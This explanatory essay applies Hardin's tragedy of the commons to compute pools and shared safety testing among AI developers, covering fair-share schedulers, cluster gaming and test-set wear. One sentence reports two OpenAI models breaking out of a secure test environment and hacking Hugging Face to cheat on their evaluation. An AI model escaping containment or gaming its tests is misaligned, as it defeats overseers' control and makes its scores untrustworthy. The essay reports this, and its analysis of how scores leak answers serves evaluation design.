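# Hardin's "mutual coercion" and the governance of shared compute and shared safety testing among AI developers

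## Hardin's argument and the kinds of shared goods

The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by people who each have a good reason to take more of it. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous with his essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published in *Science* (Hardin, 1968). He argued that people who may use a limited resource as they please will destroy it, and that appeals to their conscience make matters worse. His solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning penalties, charges or prohibitions that the people subject to them have agreed to. The essay had more than 58,000 citations on Google Scholar by 2024, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

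Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also share resources, or could. Training and running a large AI model takes compute, which is processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips in data centres. In a compute pool, several developers or research groups draw on one stock of compute under a single allocation scheme. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability. They also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Developers can share test questions, testing software, expert evaluators and secure facilities for this work. Hardin's remedy suits such sharing only if his diagnosis also fits, and that diagnosis depends on conditions he left partly unstated in 1968.

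### What Hardin wrote in 1968

Hardin took his central example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on common pastures were so "puny and stunted". In Hardin's version, a herdsman on a pasture open to all considers adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, so his gain is nearly +1. The extra animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, then another. Because the other herdsmen reason the same way, Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

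Hardin applied the same reasoning to ocean fishing, to visitors in Yosemite and, in reverse, to pollution. A polluter puts something into the air or a river instead of taking something out, but the incentive is similar because cleaning up the waste would cost the polluter more than their share of the damage.

Hardin gave two reasons against asking people to hold back. The first was that an appeal to conscience "selects for the disappearance of all conscience in the long run". Hardin meant this almost literally for family size, the subject of the essay. People who heed the appeal have fewer children than people who ignore it, so if the disposition to heed it passes from parent to child, whether by genes or by upbringing, each generation contains less of it. The second was that people who hear the appeal also hear an implied message that anyone who complies is a simpleton who stands aside while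 others help themselves. Hardin thought these conflicting messages produced little except anxiety.

The hereditary argument does not obviously apply to companies, which do not have children, but Hardin later gave a version that does. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an online economics library, he described the spoiling of a commons in two stages. First, a single selfish user gains an advantage over the restrained ones. Then some of the restrained users see that they are losing out and give up their restraint. This version is about competition and imitation rather than inheritance, so evidence about how firms behave can count for or against it.

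Most of Hardin's examples of coercion are milder than the word suggests. Nobody enjoys paying taxes, but people accept compulsory ones because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. Parking meters and fines let a city discourage all-day parking by making it expensive, without forbidding it. His sternest example was the law against bank robbery. A robber treats the bank as though it were a commons, and society prohibits this instead of appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) used this example again to explain the word "mutual". A person might like to rob banks, but will give up that freedom so that nobody else has it either.

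Hardin cared more about having a rule than about which rule it was. For crowded national parks, the essay lists five possibilities. The government could sell the parks as private property, or keep them public and ration entry by auction, by merit under some agreed standard, by lottery, or by queue. Hardin expected objections to all five but thought any of them was better than letting crowds wear the parks out.

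The essay's real target was population growth. As Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello recount in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (2019), Hardin called the freedom to breed "intolerable" and denied that families had the right, affirmed by the United Nations, to decide their own size. His conclusion about population needs further premises about births, rights and the powers of the state, so a reader can reject it and still ask whether his argument about shared resources is sound.

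### When an extra unit pays its user and harms the group

Hardin gave the reasoning in words and rough numbers, but the condition behind it can be stated exactly. Suppose one more unit of use gives its user a gain of 1 and causes a total loss of *c*, shared equally among all *n* users. The user's own share of the loss is *c*/*n*, so a self-interested user adds the unit whenever *c* is below *n*. The group gains 1 and loses *c*, so the unit harms the group whenever *c* is above 1. The trap arises when *c* is between 1 and *n*, because self-interested users then add units that harm the group.

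| Users (*n*) | Cost to all users (*c*) | Cost to the one who adds | Net gain to the one who adds | Net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −2 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.006 | +0.994 | −2 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | −19 | −99 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −99 |

When *c* is 3, a herdsman adds the animal whether the group has five members or five hundred. If everyone does so, each gains 1, bears losses of 3 and ends up 2 worse off. Group size matters for larger harms. A self-interested user in a group of five will not do damage worth more than five times the gain, but one in a group of five hundred will accept damage of up to almost five hundred times the gain. If losses are shared unequally, someone who bears half of them will stop once *c* passes 2, however many others there are.

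With Hardin's own figures, a gain of nearly +1 and a total loss of 1, the group ends up almost exactly where it was. Hardin presumably meant them as illustrations, but ruin requires the total loss, *c*, to rise above 1, which depends on how full the pasture already is. On an empty pasture, *c* is close to zero. Hardin accepted this in the Econlib entry, using the example of the early American frontier, where settlers could kill as much game as they wanted while the animals bred fast enough to replace the losses. A shared resource can be harmless for years and become a trap when demand catches up with supply.

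The same point limits how strict a rule should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a herdsman "cooperates" by keeping every animal off the grass, total benefit peaks well before everyone cooperates, because an unused pasture feeds no cattle. A rule harsh enough to remove all temptation to graze would therefore restrict grazing too much.

A charge like a parking meter's avoids this in theory. Each extra unit carries a charge equal to the loss it causes to everyone else, which is *c* − *c*/*n*. With five users and *c* = 3, the charge is 2.4. Added to the herdsman's own loss of 0.6, it makes the total cost of another animal 3, which exceeds the gain of 1, so he doesn't add it. With *c* = 0.5, the charge is 0.4 and the total cost is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so he adds the animal. The charge therefore prevents harmful units and allows useful ones, but only if whoever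 sets it knows *c*, which is a lot to expect in practice.

Many writers have turned Hardin's story into a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) gave a version with two herders in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*. If each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10 units. If both graze as many as they can sell at a profit, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that one loses 1 and the other earns 11. Whatever the other does, a herder earns one unit more by not holding back (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), so both graze too many animals and earn nothing.

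Ostrom, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on shared resources, did not dispute the arithmetic, but she objected to the game's assumptions that players cannot make binding agreements and that nothing they say to each other has any effect. Unlike prisoners, who cannot change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, herders can sometimes meet and change the rules.

Taken apart, Hardin's case for mutual coercion has four premises:

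1. The resource is an open-access commons, which anyone may use without rules and on which each user's take leaves less for the rest.
2. Voluntary restraint fails.
3. Only coercion works.
4. The people whom the coercion binds agree to it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The third also has a weak reading, that rules need an enforcer, and a strong one, that they must come from the state. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, observe that readers usually drew two inferences from Hardin: that only unpleasant consequences control behaviour, and that rules must come from the state. The 1968 text supports the first better than the second, since a parking fee needs an enforcer but not necessarily a national government. Ten years later, however, Hardin gave readers some cause for the second. In a passage that Ostrom quotes, he insisted on "a coercive force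 outside their individual psyches" and called it Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. The difference matters for companies, because a fine written into a membership agreement satisfies only the weak reading.

### Four kinds of goods

The first premise makes two claims about the resource, and economists have a term for each. A good is subtractable when one party's use leaves less for the others. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) give the example of groundwater in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of the evidence 22 years after Hardin. Once users together pump nearly as fast as the aquifer refills, each extra gallon raises everyone else's pumping costs. A good is excludable when it is easy to keep a party from using it. It is hard to keep anyone from using migratory fish or the atmosphere. Combining the two properties gives four types of goods.

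| | Hard to exclude users | Easy to exclude users |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less** | Common-pool resource: fisheries, groundwater, forests | Private good: food, clothing, cars |
| **One party's use leaves about as much** | Public good: national defence, weather forecasts, knowledge | Club good: theatres, private clubs |

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private and public. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and in 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources and proposed treating excludability and subtractability as matters of degree. A theatre, for example, is a club good with room for one more visitor on most nights, but when it gets crowded it begins to behave like a subtractable good.

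Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource, which users tend to overuse. Public goods typically have a provision problem instead, meaning that users contribute too little to create or maintain them. For example, a listener can enjoy public radio without donating, which economists call free riding. If enough listeners do this, the station closes.

The two are formally similar. In the public goods game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, players put money into a pot, the pot is multiplied by some factor *m*, and the *n* players split it evenly. A player who contributes 1 gets back *m*/*n*, so a self-interested player keeps the money whenever *m* is below *n*, although the group gains from the contribution whenever *m* is above 1. With five players and *m* = 3, each unit contributed leaves the contributor 0.4 worse off and the group 2 better off. This reverses Hardin's condition,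 in which the individual keeps the gain and the group shares the loss.

In practice, common-pool resources and public goods need different rules. An overcrowded pasture needs a limit on grazing, while a radio station that lacks donors needs a way to raise contributions. The temptation to act selfishly also differs. The benefits of a well-kept pasture go mostly to those who graze on it, so when others hold back and the grass improves, a selfish herdsman gains more by moving in. In the simple public goods game, the temptation not to contribute stays the same however many others contribute.

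Whether a good is excludable or subtractable can change, because both properties depend on the technology and institutions available, according to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020). A cheap new way to keep non-payers out can turn a public good into a club good. A disaster, or a change in the law that follows it, can also change how a good is classified. The label therefore describes a resource at a particular time and under particular arrangements, and a party that dislikes the label may be able to change it.

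### Open access is only one way to hold a resource

The main correction to Hardin concerns rules more than resources. According to Frischmann and colleagues, his pasture story confuses a kind of resource with a way of governing it, and treats every commons as open to all. Under open access, nobody owns the resource and nobody may exclude anyone. In a governed commons, a community jointly holds the resource, admits members on terms it has set, and excludes others. Frischmann and colleagues would reserve the word "commons" for the governed arrangement. In everyday speech, the word covers any resource that several parties use together, whether or not rules apply.

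Feeny and colleagues distinguish four regimes under which people may hold a common-pool resource: open access, private property, communal property and state property. Hardin's prediction fits open access well, as when whalers depleted one stock after another in the open ocean. But Feeny and colleagues report that groups holding communal property can usually exclude outsiders. They cite Japanese coastal villages with legally guaranteed fishing rights and Maine lobster crews who defend their territories without any such guarantee. This evidence comes from case studies, which probably favour arrangements that lasted long enough to be studied. The review also records failures after population growth, new technology or the arrival of a more powerful group. However, Hardin claimed that ruin is inevitable, and a modest number of lasting exceptions is enough to refute that claim.

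Some of the tragedies were caused by government controls meant to prevent them, a possibility Hardin had not considered. In 1957 the government of Nepal, alarmed by deforestation, nationalised forests that villages had often managed communally. Villagers lost control of the trees near them, and many then took what they could before someone else did. Deforestation sped up, and in 1976 the government began to experiment with restoring communal rights. Dietz and colleagues describe how officials in other countries also abolished local rules but lacked the staff to enforce their own, which created open access where there had been none.

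Hardin's favourite evidence comes from satellite photographs from 1974, which showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in the middle of devastated land in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced private ranch, whose owners divided it into five portions and moved their animals to a new one each year, so that every portion rested for four years. In the Econlib entry, Hardin credits private ownership. But the ranch also had a fence and a grazing plan, which the surrounding range lacked, and a community able to keep outsiders away could have run the same rotation. Ostrom later developed her "design principles" for lasting institutions by asking why some communities manage this and others do not.

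By 1998 Hardin had conceded much of the point. Hardin wrote that the most serious mistake in the original essay was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". Lloyd and Hardin had both analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. An unmanaged commons still ends in ruin once demand exceeds supply, but a managed one may work or fail depending on the details.

Hardin's concession is real, but it does not go as far as Ostrom's position. He still recognised only two kinds of management, socialism and private enterprise. The Econlib entry also mentions stinting, the old English custom that limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals, and says that it protected some common pastures from ruin. Hardin classes the custom as socialism. That label fits a village grazing rule poorly, and it obscures the possibility that users might write and enforce the limits themselves, which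 is the possibility that matters most for a handful of companies with a resource to share.

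## Whether shared compute is a commons

A developer that owns its chips, or rents them for its exclusive use, does not face Hardin's trap. It is the only user, so it bears the whole loss when it wastes an hour of computing. The trap arises only when the loss *c* is between 1 and *n*, which is impossible when *n* is 1. Hardin's argument can apply only where several parties use the same machines, as they would if rival developers ran a pool together or a government ran one for researchers.

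### Who shares compute in late 2026

Frontier developers rent compute from one another but, as far as public records show, do not pool it with their rivals. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic rented the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). Its owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, had merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic later booked space in SpaceX's larger Colossus 2, and Google also bought capacity.

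Anthropic leases compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and can leave on three months' notice, according to company filings described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had spare capacity because it had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres, whose chips did not match. Musk has said that SpaceX may need to take the capacity back if compute becomes extremely scarce, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026).

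Rivals also use the same cloud providers. Anthropic's infrastructure spending goes to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google therefore supplies Anthropic while competing with it, and also rents from one of the same providers. One customer's contract may leave less for the next, but that is true of anything scarce that people buy. The provider decides how much to sell and to whom, so customers can't simply take what they want.

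Teams inside one company share machines and face the temptation Hardin described, to overuse a shared resource. But they have a common employer who can restrain them. Musk told SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the time, rent from Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

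One public pool of compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives computing time, data and models to researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to operate NAIRR on a lasting basis. NSF is also setting up regional computing hubs, starting with ten, under a $100 million programme described in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

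These sums are small by industry standards. The five-year award for the NAIRR centre is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX in rent for one day. Nvidia's contribution gives a researcher at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). A DGX machine usually holds eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 32 GPUs, and Colossus 1 has nearly 7,000 times as many. NSF says that the pilot demonstrated the demand for a national resource, but its announcement gives the number of projects served and not the number turned away, so it is harder to tell how far demand exceeds supply.

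In Europe, member states pool publicly owned supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. A 2024 amendment to its rules created AI Factories, which offer that computing capacity to European users for AI training (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*).

### Why compute cannot be overgrazed

Compute is subtractable, because a chip-hour used by one party is unavailable to others. Operators can also easily exclude users by closing their accounts. A shared pool of compute is therefore a club good, usually a crowded one, whereas Hardin's pasture was a common-pool resource.

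A bigger difference is how today's use affects tomorrow's supply. Uneaten grass is still there the next day and keeps growing, while an unused GPU-hour is lost. Heavy use today also leaves practically the same number of chips for tomorrow. Chips do age, but mostly because better ones come out. Overuse therefore can't destroy a compute pool the way overgrazing destroys the pasture in Hardin's example.

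They can still harm each other. Suppose a member of a full pool runs a routine experiment worth 1 to them, delaying another member's job worth 3. The pool is 2 worse off, as in Hardin's case with *c* = 3. If the delayed job is worth only 0.5, the pool gains 0.5. While chips stand idle, *c* is zero and everyone should run whatever they like. Owners want their cluster full, so fullness is not the warning sign it is on a pasture, and the damage depends instead on whose work goes first.

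The nearest thing to overgrazing is a fault called thrashing, in which a machine takes on more tasks than its memory can hold and spends its time moving data in and out. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) reports thrashing in experiments with a scheduler (the program that decides whose job runs next) that handed out a fixed number of slots per machine. Thrashing lowers total output, so the members have less to share, but the machine recovers as soon as the excess tasks stop.

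Misuse of a compute pool therefore leads to queues and badly ordered work. This can hurt a developer who needs a result before a deadline, but it is a weaker reason for Hardin's sense of emergency, because the pool's members can change bad rules next month and still have every chip.

### The case for calling it a commons anyway

Garrido-Merchán takes the opposite view and treats compute as one of five layers of an AI commons. The others are data, models, energy, and "knowledge and evaluation", which includes test sets and shared software. The taxonomy crosses these layers with Ostrom's eight design principles, such as clear boundaries, monitoring, graduated penalties and a say for users in changing the rules. The resulting grid has forty cells for classifying any institution that governs AI resources collectively.

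To qualify as a layer, a resource must be subtractable in a way that matters for governance, meaning that uncontrolled use or too little upkeep degrades it. Garrido-Merchán calls compute the most clearly rival of the five layers. Compute still qualifies even though it is easy to exclude users, but that ease makes it "the layer where a commons is hardest to sustain", because access to a resource that is easy to meter and deny tends to become restricted.

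Much of the disagreement is about what "commons" means. Garrido-Merchán defines a commons by who holds the decision rights, so a resource closed to outsiders counts if a defined community sets its own rules for it. This definition is reasonable and close to the one Frischmann and colleagues prefer. But under it, compute can be a commons whether or not Hardin's prediction applies. A group of developers could jointly own a data centre and vote on its rules without ever facing the problem of outsiders using it.

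Even on this definition, the examples are weak. Garrido-Merchán classes NAIRR as a "state-anchored quasi-commons" because administrators, rather than users, decide who is eligible and how much each gets. EuroHPC matches one of Ostrom's principles, since its national centres are nested within a European body, but its users do not fully govern it either. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions for anyone designing a pool. The most important is whether the members would write the allocation rules themselves.

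Garrido-Merchán's other argument is that if developers pool chips to train a model and one company keeps the model to itself, the pool has spread the work but not control of the model. This seems right, but it is a complaint about who benefits, and Hardin's remedy was meant for a resource that its users are wearing out.

### How people game a shared cluster

Hardin's reasoning predicts that members of a compute pool will ask for more than they need, hold on to machines they aren't using and describe every job as urgent. Each of these behaviors gets the member more compute, while the other members bear most of the delay.

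Ghodsi and colleagues describe two real cases. A cloud provider set separate quotas for the "map" and "reduce" stages of a common kind of data-processing job. Some users found the map quota was low, so they wrote their map work to run in the reduce slots. In the other case, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time. Users met the target by running busy-loops, which keep a processor working without computing anything useful.

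The busy-loops are the more instructive case because the company was measuring use, and its meter correctly recorded the machines as constantly running. The two anecdotes show that people will waste a shared resource to keep their claim on it when the rule gives them a reason to. They do not show how common this behaviour is, and both involve users of large clusters rather than rival AI companies.

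A scheduler can also unintentionally reward lying. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cluster with 100 processors and 100 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and two users whose tasks each need 1 processor and 2 GB. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, leaving half the processors idle. If the scheduler is designed to keep as much of the hardware busy as possible, a user can gain an advantage by falsely claiming to need 2 processors per task. The scheduler then favours that user's tasks because they appear to use all the processors and memory.

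### A rule under which lying does not pay

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule that removes this reward. It builds on max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible. If three users each want as much of a single resource as they can get, each gets a third. If one of them wants only 20%, that user gets 20% and the other two get 40% each. Users gain nothing by asking for more than they need. But max-min fairness for a single resource does not settle how to divide resources when one user mainly needs processors and another mainly needs memory.

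Dominant Resource Fairness evens out users' dominant shares, where a user's dominant share is the largest fraction they take of any one resource. In the paper's example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. If A goes first, the allocation runs as follows.

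| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 GB |

A ends with three tasks and B with two. A holds two thirds of the memory and B holds two thirds of the processors, so each does better than it would with half the cluster.

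If A now claims to need 6 GB per task, each task counts as 3/9 of the memory, and A's recorded share rises faster. After two tasks each, 1 processor and 4 GB are left, which is not enough memory for another of A's tasks at the claimed size. A finishes with two tasks instead of three. If B exaggerates instead and claims 2 GB per task, processors are still B's dominant resource, and B gets two tasks as before. Exaggerating the need for the dominant resource makes each task count for more of the user's share, while a small exaggeration of the other resource has no effect.

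A market does not have this property. If the two users start with equal shares of every resource and trade, B's false claim of 2 GB raises B's share of the processors from 55% to 60% and cuts A's share of the memory from 91% to 80%. The market's advantage is that it uses the machines more fully than Dominant Resource Fairness does when both users are honest.

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue that protection against lying matters little when jobs arrive and finish at random, and that another rule, proportional fairness, is preferable. They may well be right about a cluster with a constant stream of jobs from many users. Their argument is less reassuring for a pool of five companies that plan their training runs months ahead and know roughly what the others are doing.

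Rules about shares also can't determine whether a job is worth running. Dominant Resource Fairness stops user A from gaining by overstating its memory needs, but it treats a trivial experiment and an important one alike if both users describe their tasks truthfully.

### When needs change over time

Dominant Resource Fairness also ignores past use, so a member who uses little for months gets no credit for it when a large job comes along. In an example from *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023), three users share 6 units over five periods and have the same average demand. A scheduler that applies max-min fairness separately in each period gives one user 10 units in total and another only 5, because the second user's demand comes when everybody else is busy too.

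Their scheme, Karma, tracks what each user donates and borrows. Each user has a guaranteed share and donates whatever part of it they don't need. A donor earns one credit for each donated unit that someone borrows, and a borrower spends one credit for each unit. Because Karma guarantees only part of each user's fair share, it also gives out free credits to make up for the rest. When borrowers want more than the pool can supply, those who have received the least so far go first.

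Under Karma, users cannot increase their total by overstating what they need. They could gain a little by understating it, but only if they knew everyone's future demands perfectly, and a wrong guess could greatly reduce their total. In tests on real workloads, Karma kept average performance the same as under max-min fairness and reduced the gap between users by a factor of up to about 2.4.

In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study pools whose members bring their own machines, as AI developers probably would. They point out that Karma, at some settings of the guaranteed share, can leave a member worse off than if it had never joined. A system with this flaw may collapse as members leave.

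They illustrate the fairness problem with three members who each contribute 1 unit in each of three rounds. Two members want 2 units in every round. The third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants 6. If the pool applies max-min fairness round by round, the first two members end with 4 units each and the third with 1, although it lent its whole share in the first two rounds. If the other two had repaid those loans in the last round, the third member would have received all 3 units in that round, and everyone would have finished with 3.

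Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule, LendRecoup, that repays lenders in this way and leaves no useful capacity idle. Under this rule, members can't gain in the current round by lying, but they can lie now to gain later. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats members alike can repay lenders, waste nothing and remove every incentive to lie. Members of a pool of frontier developers would think ahead, so the pool would have to give up at least one of these properties. It could accept some idle chips, some unpaid loans or some lying, though accepting lying would call for audits.

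### Hardin's five methods in computing

All five of the methods that Hardin listed for crowded parks have counterparts in computing.

| Hardin's method | Counterpart in computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | A developer buys chips or leases a whole data centre | Chips stand idle unless the owner rents them out |
| Auction | Users bid money or credits for time | With money, the richest member can outbid the rest |
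| Merit | Administrators choose projects, or users must meet a standard | Users learn to meet the standard on paper |
| Lottery | The scheduler draws tickets to decide whose job runs next | Urgent work may have to wait |
| Queue | First come, first served | Members join early, before they need the time |

Frontier developers mostly rely on sales to allocate compute. NAIRR comes closest to allocating it by merit, since its administrators judge who may use it and for what. The search company with the 80% target also used a merit rule, but the standard was easy to fake, and users faked it by running busy-loops.

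Bidding with credits might discourage false claims of urgency. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested a different scheme of the same name on people recruited online. The experiment repeatedly paired participants at random, and they bid credits for a resource according to how urgently they needed it at that moment. Whoever took the resource gave credits to the person who yielded, and nobody could trade credits for anything else. Someone who treated every round as an emergency would soon run out. Nearly everyone did better than under random allocation, even though participants did not bid as theory recommends. Companies with billions at stake may behave differently, but their claims of urgency would also be more believable if making them used up something the companies will want later.

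Anthropic has used an idea like Hardin's parking meter with its own customers. Before it rented Colossus 1, it was short of capacity on weekday mornings in the United States, so it made use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count for more of a subscriber's limit (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). This moved some demand to quieter hours, but it added no capacity, and demand kept growing.

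Max-min fairness and related rules are closer to stinting, the system of grazing limits on old English pastures, than to anything on Hardin's list. Unlike a stint, each user's limit changes with what the others need.

### Who pays for the chips

These methods all assume that the chips already exist. But somebody has to buy them, and a compute pool has a provision problem because each member would rather keep its own chips and draw on everybody else's. Suppose a developer keeps a chip busy 60% of the time, so it gets 0.6 useful hours per hour. If it puts the chip into a pool with four other developers, and the pool keeps the chip busy all the time and splits the hours evenly, the group as a whole gains 0.4 useful hours per hour, but the contributor gets only 0.2, down from 0.6.

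Metering shows who used what, so the pool could tie each member's share to its contribution, as Zahedi and Freeman assume. This deals with free riding but leaves three other reasons not to join. Members gain from pooling only if they are busy at different times, and frontier developers tend to be short of compute all the time. A developer with idle chips can rent them out for cash, as SpaceX does, instead of lending them for credits. Lending compute may also help a competitor overtake the lender. When SpaceX leased out Colossus 1, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued that a company hoping to keep up with the best models would not give up computing capacity, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

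Public pools have another form of this problem because they serve users who cannot afford their own chips. If the operator charges the full cost of every metered hour, the pool becomes another cloud provider and loses those users. If it charges less, someone else has to cover the difference in advance, since the pool must have chips before it can meter their use.

At NAIRR, that someone is partly the government and partly a group of more than 25 private partners. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, so at least one frontier developer gives to a pool built for others. These companies presumably have their own reasons, such as getting researchers used to their products, but nothing obliges them to continue. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes the pilot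 as having depended on "a lot of goodwill from resource providers". The new $35 million award does not change this, because it pays for operations and coordination, not for buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

Hardin's example of compulsory taxes fits this problem better than his pasture does. Taxpayers fund the NSF whether or not they use a GPU, and voters can change the arrangement. A pool of private developers would need an equivalent, such as a membership fee that each company owes even in years when it would rather buy its own chips.

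## Whether shared safety testing is a commons

Heavy use can ruin a safety test. A developer that repeatedly sees its scores on the same questions can learn to do well on them without getting better at anything else. If the questions leak, they may stop working for everyone. This part of shared safety testing is therefore closer to Hardin's pasture than shared compute is, since heavy use does not damage the chips in a compute pool.

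Shared testing involves at least four goods, which fail in different ways.

| Good | Does one party's use leave less? | Is it easy to exclude users? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test sets, whose questions the tester keeps from developers | Yes, through repeated scoring and leaks | Yes, until the questions leak | Scores stop measuring ability |
| Evaluators' time and secure access | Yes | Yes | Queues and rushed work |
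| Methods and findings | No | Not after publication | Too few people pay to produce them |
| Credibility of testing | Yes, when someone abuses it | No | One abuser makes everyone's results less believable |

### How a test set wears out

A test score is an estimate, based on *n* questions, of how a model would do on every question of that kind. With one model and 10,000 questions, the estimate is usually within a percentage point of the truth.

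The estimate gets worse when a developer asks for many scores. Suppose it makes *k* requests, or queries, on a test of *n* questions. If it chose all *k* models before seeing any score, a few will score well by luck, but the largest error grows only as the square root of (ln *k*)/*n*. If it designs each model using earlier scores, the error can grow as the square root of *k*/*n*. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives both results. With 10,000 questions and 100 queries, and ignoring constants, the error is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

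Even a developer with no ability can produce this kind of error. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the developer submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set usually scores within a point of 50%. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 50.4%. It then submits the majority answer to each question. Voting combines the sets' small advantages, so this final set scores about 53%, though it would score about 50% on fresh questions. With 10,000 random sets instead of 100, the final score would be about 79%.

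Nobody leaked a question in this example. The scores alone gave the answers away, a little at a time.

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes the worst case differently. Reusing the whole test set for every query guarantees no more accuracy than splitting it into *k* parts and using a fresh part each time. Over 100 queries, a set of 10,000 questions may therefore give no more accuracy than 100 fresh questions per query. This makes a test set subtractable, and unlike grass, it is replenished only when somebody writes new questions.

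### Whose scores become unreliable

Wear on a safety test is a tragedy of the commons only if it harms others. If a developer receives its scores in private and tells nobody, the wear affects only that developer. Its later scores become unreliable, but a rival that has never seen those scores can still get an accurate result from the same test.

The loss becomes shared when developers see one another's results. Suppose five developers each make 20 queries on a test of 10,000 questions. If they learn nothing from one another, the worst-case error for each is the square root of 20/10,000, or about 0.045. If they all see every score and know which model earned it, each can exploit 100 queries and the error rises to 0.10. Every extra query then gives the developer that made it a useful hint but makes the test less reliable for all five. A public leaderboard that publishes scores as they come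 in creates roughly this situation.

Test questions can spread too, because an evaluator has to send them to the model, usually through the servers of the company that runs it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies that host their own models can collect every prompt sent to them by Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous models. A tester can forbid this by contract or run the model in a secure facility, but both take work.

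The model being tested may also try to gain an advantage. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Leaked test questions do more harm than leaked scores. Once the questions are on the web, any developer that uses web text may train on them, perhaps without noticing. Nobody can then keep users out, so the questions change from a club good to a common-pool resource.

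### Rationing what developers learn

Releasing scores causes much of the wear, so a tester can slow it by releasing less information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a program called Thresholdout that controls the developer's access to the held-out questions. For each model, the program compares the score on the developer's own training data with the score on the held-out set. If the scores are close, it reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of the training data that do not carry over to new questions. The program then returns the held-out score with random noise added.

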